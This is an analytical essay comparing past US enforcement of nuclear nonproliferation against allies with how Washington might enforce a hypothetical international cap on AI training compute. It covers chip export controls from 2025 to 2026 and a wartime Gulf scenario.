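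There are several objections to Miller's statistics. Countries that depend on the United States often have its protection, so they have less need for a bomb as well as more to lose by building one. The same correlation would appear if protection were the main reason they didn't build one. Julia Macdonald points out in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was restricting exports in the same years, which makes the effect of American policy difficult to isolate. Kaplow warns that the causes of proliferation may have changed as technology spread and treaties developed, so it is risky to treat half a century as one sample. Since only a dozen or so governments started programs after 1960, reclassifying a few could also change the result.

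Miller may also be too pessimistic about sanctions once a program is under way. In a study of Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, Jacob (2023) finds that sanctions sometimes helped to end programs by limiting resources or changing the government's motives. Miller's selection argument is still persuasive, because leaders who fear a penalty should react before they have spent years on a weapons program. But a government that was deterred early may leave no record of having wanted a bomb, so nobody can count these successes directly.

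### Democracies and dictatorships

Shymanska (2018), in *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation*, tests whether Washington is more tolerant of democracies. She uses Polity IV, a data set that scores countries' political systems, and sorts 12 countries by how the United States treated them:

- India, Pakistan and Israel faced little lasting pressure.
- Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for rewards.
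- South Korea and Taiwan faced coercion but received security incentives afterwards.
- Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea faced the harshest measures.

She finds that less democratic governments met harsher treatment, though alignment with Washington softened it. In her view, the countries Washington tolerated were democratic, friendly and aligned at the same time. She thinks this policy is sensible because democracies reveal their intentions while dictators hide theirs. Public opinion may reinforce the policy. In survey experiments she cites, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found British and American adults less willing to attack a nuclear program in a democracy.

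The pattern depends heavily on how she treats Pakistan. Generals ruled the country during the waivers of the 1980s and again in 2001, so Washington was most generous to Pakistan when Pakistan was least democratic. She also credits India with openness because an Indian official explained his country's objections to the NPT in 1967. But India denied planning a bomb, and its 1974 test surprised Washington.

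West Germany would be an even harder case for Shymanska, because it was a friendly democracy and a treaty ally, and American officials still worked to keep it from getting a bomb. She leaves Germany out because she counts it as a great power. But her sample includes Ukraine, which scored 6 out of 10 for democracy in 1991 and still had to disarm. Democracy probably made it easier for presidents to defend the exceptions for Israel and India, but it did not guarantee a country an exception.

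### Ten cases compared

The explanations are easier to judge side by side. "Fallback" here means the effort to prevent tests and declarations after prevention had failed.

| Country and relation to Washington | Dependence | Stage when Washington acted | Competing American aim | Main tools | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s: ally | Very high | No bomb program | Unity of NATO | Conditional protection, share in planning | No bomb | Leverage, collusion |
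| France, 1969–75: ally | Low | Already armed | Stronger defence against Moscow | Secret help | Better missiles | Containment |
| Israel, 1961–69: partner | Moderate, for arms | Reactor, then probably bombs | Avoiding a fight at home | Visits, talks over jets | Hidden bomb | Fallback |
| India, 1974–80: non-aligned | Low, except for fuel | After a test | Limiting Soviet influence | Fuel licences | Kept its program | Weak leverage |
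| South Korea, 1975–76: ally | Very high | Before it had a plant | Reassuring an ally | Reactor loan, wider warnings | Plant cancelled | Inhibition, leverage |
| Taiwan, 1976–88: ally, then partner | Very high | Reactor and laboratories | Few | Direct demands, a spy | Reactor closed | Inhibition, leverage |
| South Africa, 1977: neither ally nor adversary | Limited | Test site ready | Ending apartheid | Protests after a Soviet warning | No test, but six bombs by 1989 | Collusion, fallback |
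| Pakistan, 1979–90: partner | Mutual | Building, then running a plant | War in Afghanistan | Aid cuts, waivers, limits | Bomb, no test until 1998 | Containment, fallback |
| North Korea, 1994: adversary | Very low | Plutonium available | Avoiding war | Oil and promised reactors | Freeze, later a bomb | Weak leverage |
| Iran, 2018–26: adversary | Very low | Enriching uranium | Protecting oil shipping | Sanctions, bombing, blockade | Plants hit, uranium unresolved | Weak leverage |

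Friendship by itself predicts little. Washington helped France but pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard, though all three were allies. Dependence predicts the outcome better, since the three most dependent countries all ended up without a bomb. But Washington also caught those three early, so the table doesn't show the effect of dependence separately from that of early detection. If Washington feared a chain reaction, we would expect it to have opposed every case after 1964. This explanation fits nearly all of them except France, but it doesn't predict how hard Washington would push.

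Containment explains U.S. policy toward France and the sudden change in policy toward Pakistan. It is less useful for explaining the change toward Israel in 1969, because the Soviet threat changed little between Johnson's last months and Nixon's first year. But Nixon and Kissinger cared less about proliferation than their predecessors, and none of the main theories puts much weight on the beliefs of individual presidents.

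No single theory fits all ten cases, but several are compatible with one another. Washington usually preferred that other countries not have the bomb. It pushed hardest when a government depended on the United States, when the weapons program was young, and when pressure did not endanger something Washington wanted more. When it failed to stop a program, it tried to prevent a nuclear test. This comparison leaves out the countries that never started a weapons program, which matter most to Miller's argument.

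### The debate over allied bombs in 2026

Until recently, most Americans who worried about proliferation had adversaries in mind. Dalton now counts six friendly states with some public debate about acquiring their own nuclear weapons: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. These states have long feared Russia, China or North Korea, and their doubts about American protection have grown under Donald Trump, whose administration tends to see allies as free riders.

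Some American writers think the United States could benefit from allies having their own nuclear weapons. An ally with such weapons might deter an attack without the help of American troops, which would cost the United States less and let it concentrate on China. The theoretical case goes back to Kenneth Waltz, who argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious. Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, once wrote that the balance of power against China must sometimes come before non-proliferation. But since taking office, he has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" allies getting nuclear weapons, particularly in Europe.

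Dalton thinks the supposed savings would not materialize. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, it would still expect American help, and China would still plan to strike American forces nearby. The United States would have less control over the crisis but remain exposed to it. He cites South Korea's former president Yoon Suk Yeol, who sent drones over Pyongyang in 2024, apparently to provoke a response that would justify martial law. The episode would have been more dangerous if South Korea had been nuclear-armed.

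He also revives the argument about collusion. If Washington helped its friends to arm, China and Russia would have less reason to refrain from helping theirs, and Russia has already stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus. An ally would face years of danger before its weapons could protect it, perhaps until it had 100 or more that could survive an attack. During that time it might need American protection, which could draw the United States into the war that the ally's bomb was supposed to keep Americans out of.

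Supporters can fairly answer that Britain and France have had the bomb for decades without causing such disasters. Dalton replies that, unlike South Korea and Poland, neither is on the front line. His prediction that other countries would follow is less certain, given Coe's evidence that past chain reactions of proliferation were modest. But Washington was trying to stop those chain reactions, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if it approved.

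Dalton is also pessimistic about leverage. He thinks American power to coerce allies has declined, and that allies who already expect Washington to abandon them have probably taken that risk into account. A threat to leave then adds little, because $q$ is nearly as high as $p$. He wants Washington to state clearly what would follow if an ally built a bomb, and to make its protection explicitly conditional on restraint.

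CSIS interviewed 42 American experts, and 40 said that people in their circles often discuss nuclear proliferation by friendly countries. Nineteen thought attitudes had become more favourable over the past five or ten years, but 21 still described the expert community as mostly opposed or were opposed themselves. Thirty considered a formal change in American policy highly unlikely. Seven thought quiet tolerance was becoming plausible, and five more could imagine it in the long run or after a shock such as a crisis over Taiwan.

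Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more opposed than experts on grand strategy or particular regions. This may be because they know the risks better, though they have also built careers around the existing rules. The interviewees were a small group who worked at think tanks and universities, so their answers cannot show what a President would do. Thirty-five of them thought the government offices that traditionally vet such decisions had weakened or stopped working, which would make the President's personal views matter more.

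If Miller is right, sanctions work mainly because leaders expect them before starting a program. Even if official policy stays the same, an ally that hears Americans discuss its bomb as a possible benefit may expect a lighter penalty. Some of the experts also feared that an ally would miscalculate by threatening to build a bomb to get better protection, and that Washington would tell it to go ahead.

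### Whether the law would bind against an ally

Dalton describes a choice between tolerating an ally's bomb and imposing mandatory sanctions that would break the alliance. Highsmith, who handled the sanctions laws at the State Department for 28 years, shows that the penalties would come in stages and that a President could waive many of them.

If a treaty ally gave three months' notice, left the NPT and ended full-scope safeguards, the President could waive the resulting bans on nuclear exports, foreign aid and Export-Import Bank support. Most allies receive no aid anyway. But the President could not waive the Arms Export Control Act's ban on US government weapons sales and leases to a country that had materially broken its non-proliferation commitments to the United States. American companies could still get licences for their own arms sales. The same penalties would apply if the ally stayed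 in the treaty and secretly removed nuclear material from inspection.

A nuclear test would trigger the broader sanctions imposed on India and Pakistan in 1998. They would also stop commercial arms sales, and again only a new law could lift them. An ally that relied on American aircraft and missiles could have trouble keeping its forces ready just as its neighbours were reacting to its bomb.

An ally that built the bomb today would not get the same legal protection as Israel by staying silent about it. Unlike Israel, today's allies have promised both the NPT's members and the United States not to build weapons, so secrecy could hide a violation but would not make it legal.

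Most of these penalties depend on a finding by the President, which is their weak point. Highsmith says a President with reliable information must make a determination and cannot ignore the law. In practice, presidents have avoided or delayed unwelcome findings about friends, as they did with Pakistan. Such findings would be much harder to avoid or delay if an ally openly left the NPT or tested a bomb.

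A President who wanted to protect an ally could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, but he could not order other countries to keep selling it nuclear fuel. An exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, like India's in 2008, would need the consent of every member, including China and Russia. The President would also need Congress to ease U.S. sanctions. Congress began easing the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan within weeks, but Highsmith doubts that an ally could count on it to act so quickly again.

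## Whether Washington would enforce AI limits on friendly states

If an ally built a nuclear bomb, American officials would know which laws it had triggered, but they have no comparable laws for artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so any forecast about enforcement has to assume a hypothetical agreement.

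The United States and China have at least started talking. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Before Trump met Xi Jinping that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

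The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The dialogue's only public result is the oral understanding about military decisions, and nobody has announced a way to check it, a limit on training AI, or any rule for other countries.

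### How a treaty might work

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Most treaty proposals would limit the amount of calculation, which is easier to measure than what a model can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed. It would stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's researchers think such AI could wipe out humanity.

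Their draft would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

To make the cap enforceable, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. An H100 performs up to $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, reaching the cap would take

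$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds, or about four years.}$$

That margin is comfortable, but it would shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability each year to a third of the previous year's level. After five such years, 16 chips could do in six days what once took them four years. The draft therefore restricts research on AI methods as well as the use of chips, and provides for interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

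The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. The council could require a country to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only by consensus. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the work.

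The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes no exception for friendly states. They mention that India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb outside the NPT, and they argue that even one superintelligence built outside their agreement would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, Washington could not treat a friend's AI program the way it treated Israel's nuclear program, which it tolerated as long as Israel kept quiet about it.

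Because inspections would require consensus, Washington could protect a friend by refusing to approve one. China could do the same for its own friends. Neither could easily keep the evidence from the other, since the agreement's technical body would have to give both countries everything it collected. The proposal also depends on political will that, by its own account, does not exist.

### American chip controls, 2025–2026

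The closest evidence is how the United States controls exports of AI chips. This evidence is imperfect because the controls are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power from China and do not limit what a friendly state may build for itself.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including India, Israel, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, faced import limits. China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a near-total ban. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also controlled the weights of closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

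On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Those protests may have mattered, but the new administration also wanted to sell more chips and had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's rule.

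The decision also left an opening for Chinese companies to get chips through their operations abroad. The Commerce Department closed that opening a year later with guidance dated May 31, 2026. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

Meanwhile, Washington signed a separate AI cooperation framework with the Emirates in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

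On July 10, 2026, the United States gave the Emirates much better terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the Emirati government and approved companies import AI chips without a licence. It also moved the Emirates into a group of favoured destinations that includes Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India. Other Emirati buyers, including state-owned corporations not on the approved list, still need licences. Two Emirati AI companies are on the list, but they must become American companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to stay on it.

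The Commerce Department publicly linked the Emirates' easier access to chips to their earlier help in a war. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), a statement from the department's export-control bureau, cites Emirati support in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites the Emirates' reaffirmed promise to match their AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. The war cannot be the whole explanation, because the two governments had agreed on the framework before it started. Saudi Arabia has not received the same status.

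### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026 the administration formally rescinded and replaced the Diffusion Rule. The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre provides such companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The rule covers customers from Iran, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes too. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

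With this threshold, current policy is much looser than the limits in the MIRI draft. The times below assume the chips run at half their top speed.

| Computing power, in H100s | Why the figure matters | Time to reach the draft treaty's cap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft | 4 years |
| About 750 | Most that a data centre can provide to restricted customers before the new control applies | 31 days |
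| 100,000 | A very large data centre | Under 6 hours |

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. About 40 countries already needed them (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). The additions include Thailand, a treaty ally, and Singapore, which hosts American warships. If a government tolerates evasion, Commerce may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers in most other friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says those without separate approval will face immediate disruption.

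In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the United States' main rival, in return for a 25% fee, according to Pillsbury, and the Commerce Department now reviews these sales case by case. Allowing them may make it harder for the United States to persuade friendly states that a cap on AI is about safety.

Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. The rule is only weeks old, and nobody knows how readily officials will grant licences or use the penalties against a friendly government.

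### Which friends depend on Washington

The last column below is inferred from what each state would lose, whether it could replace the loss, and whether complying would spare it punishment. No American government has tried to enforce an AI limit on any of these states.

| State | What it needs from Washington | What Washington wants from it | Likely leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | Chips, air defence | Wartime help, investment | High in peacetime, lower in a war |
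| Saudi Arabia | Chips, air defence | Oil, investment, ties with Israel | High in peacetime, lower in a war |
| Britain | Chips, submarine missiles | Intelligence, bases | High, and an American company owns its leading laboratory, Google DeepMind |
| France | Chips | Support in Europe | Moderate, since it has its own developer, Mistral, and its own nuclear force |
| Israel | Chips, arms | Help against Iran, chip design | High on paper, weaker because of American politics |
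| Japan | Chips, troops | Bases, chipmaking machines and materials | High, but mutual |
| South Korea | Chips, troops | Memory chips, shipbuilding | High, but mutual |
| India | Chips | A counterweight to China | Moderate, as with Tarapur's fuel |

All eight want chips designed by American companies, so Washington has more leverage than it had in the 1970s, when it was one of several reactor suppliers. But no country makes these chips alone. A Taiwanese company manufactures the most advanced ones with Dutch machines, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they use. If Washington wanted to cut off South Korea, it would have to consider that Seoul could withhold memory from Nvidia.

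China is the obvious alternative supplier, though its chips are weaker and it cannot make enough of them. If China joined the agreement and refused to sell to violators, most friendly states would have no other supplier. Canada and France put South Korea in a similar position in 1975 by cooperating with Washington. If China stayed out, every American threat to withhold chips would encourage friendly states to buy Chinese ones.

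A chip embargo would also work slowly, since chips already delivered can run for years. India had the same advantage with its American fuel. An embargo would hurt an AI company sooner than a power station, because the company's competitors would buy faster chips every year, but it would not stop a training run that had already begun.

### The case that dependent friends would have to comply

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear programs even though both feared for their survival. An advanced AI model would be worth less to most friendly governments than a bomb was to South Korea's Park Chung-hee. These governments also depend on American chips at least as heavily as he depended on American reactors. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted that two of its leading AI companies must become American or lose their guaranteed place on the approved list.

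Washington would also have a stronger motive to enforce limits on friendly states than it had in most nuclear cases. A friendly state's nuclear weapons threatened the United States mainly by drawing it into a war or encouraging other countries to arm. If a friendly state lost control of a dangerous AI system, or if someone stole it, the system could harm Americans directly. China would also have little reason to keep to a limit that American partners were free to exceed. The treaty would make explicit the collusion between superpowers that Coe and Vaynman describe.

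This case assumes that Washington believes in the danger, which it may not. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", according to VOA. South Korea, by contrast, faced an administration that really did not want it to have plutonium. A president who had signed an AI agreement reluctantly, or inherited it, might not risk much to enforce it.

The forecast would be in doubt if a state that relied on American chips broke an AI limit in peacetime, when Washington needed no special favour from it, and the United States kept supplying the chips. A friendly state that never came close to the limit would provide little evidence either way.

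### The case that useful friends would get exemptions

The United States waived its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan and again at the start of the American war there in 2001. It also dropped its demands on Israel when enforcing them looked too damaging. Chip policy has already shown some of the same tendencies. The administration dropped the country tiers for chip exports amid complaints from allies, and it rewarded the United Arab Emirates for helping in a war.

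Exemptions would also be easy to arrange, since AI rules leave officials even more discretion than nuclear law does. The Commerce Department can add a company to an approved list or grant a licence without waiting for Congress. Officials could also exempt a friendly state without announcing it, by declining to approve an inspection or by treating the data as inconclusive, much as presidents avoided unwelcome findings about friends' nuclear programs.

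Still, the evidence from chips is weaker than it looks, because the Emirates received better terms without having broken any limit. Their case shows that Washington rewards help, but not whether it would forgive a violation. The November rule is evidence against leniency toward Thailand and Singapore, though neither was fighting beside the United States.

This forecast would be wrong if Washington cut off a partner's chip supply, and kept it cut off, while relying on that partner in a war. A public reprimand would not refute it, since Reagan repeatedly warned Zia while aid to Pakistan continued.

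### The case that the nuclear comparison fails

Private companies develop most advanced AI, and many of the largest are American, whereas governments ran the nuclear programs in this history. This could make enforcement easier, because Washington can give orders to an American company that operates a data centre in Abu Dhabi or owns a laboratory in London. It could also make enforcement less likely, because the company would lobby against the order and its losses would fall on an American business. The requirement that two Emirati companies become American would have both effects.

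The larger difference is that a cap would restrain American companies most. When the United States told South Korea to give up reprocessing, it already had thousands of warheads of its own, and the NPT let it keep them. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would have to stop its own companies from advancing before it could ask anything of France or the Emirates, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up its technological lead. An agreement that exempted American laboratories would be more like the NPT. Friendly states might accept that, as they accepted the NPT, but China almost certainly would not.

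Washington would also have less time to prevent a violation. Nuclear plants take years to build, which gave it time to press Israel and South Korea repeatedly. A large data centre could exceed the draft cap within hours, so diplomacy would usually begin after the violation.

By then the resulting model might be easy to copy. A country that gives up a bomb must hand over or dismantle something, and inspectors can measure the plutonium. A model's weights fit on a few disks, so a government that agreed to delete them could keep a copy that nobody would find. If a developer published the weights, no agreement with the developer's government could get them back. The Diffusion Rule applied only to closed models for much the same reason.

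A small AI cluster is harder to detect than a nuclear reactor, since sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and even a small reactor takes up a building. Training the most powerful models is easier to detect because it takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and satellites and utility companies can spot sites of that size. The MIRI draft relies on detecting these large sites, which would work less well every year if algorithms kept improving.

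These differences are serious, but they do not all point to the same outcome. Speed, copying and small clusters would make an AI limit harder to enforce on anyone, friend or enemy. They do not explain why Washington would treat Israel differently from Iran, and that is the part of the nuclear record most likely to carry over. (This is a judgment about politics, and a different design of AI or treaty could upset it.)

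The nuclear comparison would hold up well if Washington detected a friendly state's forbidden training run, stopped it by threatening to withhold chips, and could confirm that no copy of the model remained. It would also hold up well if Washington found the run but excused it for the sake of an alliance.

### A Gulf partner breaks the cap during a war

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and the United States is at war in the Gulf. A partner there hosts American aircraft and protects tankers. It also has a monitored data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which it is allowed to use to run existing models. It starts training a new model, perhaps because it wants better air-defence software and thinks Washington will not object until the war is over.

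At half speed, the chips would pass the cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP in five hours and 37 minutes. Inspectors stationed at the site might notice in time. A special inspection requires 24 hours' notice, so the run would have reached more than four times the cap before inspectors arrived. After 23 days it would have reached about 100 times the cap. Washington could no longer prevent a violation, but it could still affect how capable the model became and who got a copy.

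Washington's best option would depend on who ran the data centre. If an American company did, the President could order it to shut the chips down immediately, and the partner would have to seize the site to continue. If a local state company did, Washington could threaten sanctions or stop deliveries of new chips, though stopping deliveries would not affect the current run. The partner could respond by closing its airspace. It is hard to imagine the United States attacking the data centre while American pilots were based a few miles away.

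The record suggests, but cannot prove, that Washington would first demand privately that the partner stop. If the partner refused, American officials would probably settle for a promise not to publish the model, share it or use it outside the war. They would keep supplying chips, or delay a shipment without saying why. Reagan handled Pakistan's enrichment in much the same way.

China's role makes this case different from Pakistan's. Tolerating Pakistan's enrichment did not release Moscow from any limit on its own weapons. Here Beijing would receive the same monitoring data as Washington and could call for an inspection. If Washington refused to consent to the inspection, China could let one of its own companies exceed the cap and cite the Gulf partner as the reason. The President would then have to weigh access to the partner's airfields against preserving the whole agreement.

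That ought to make a wartime exemption less attractive than it was in the 1980s. A President who thought a Chinese superintelligence was close would probably enforce the cap and risk losing the airfields. One who thought the danger was decades away, or exaggerated, would probably waive the cap to keep the airfields and hope to restore it after the war. By then the partner would have a finished model and, quite possibly, a copy of it somewhere else.
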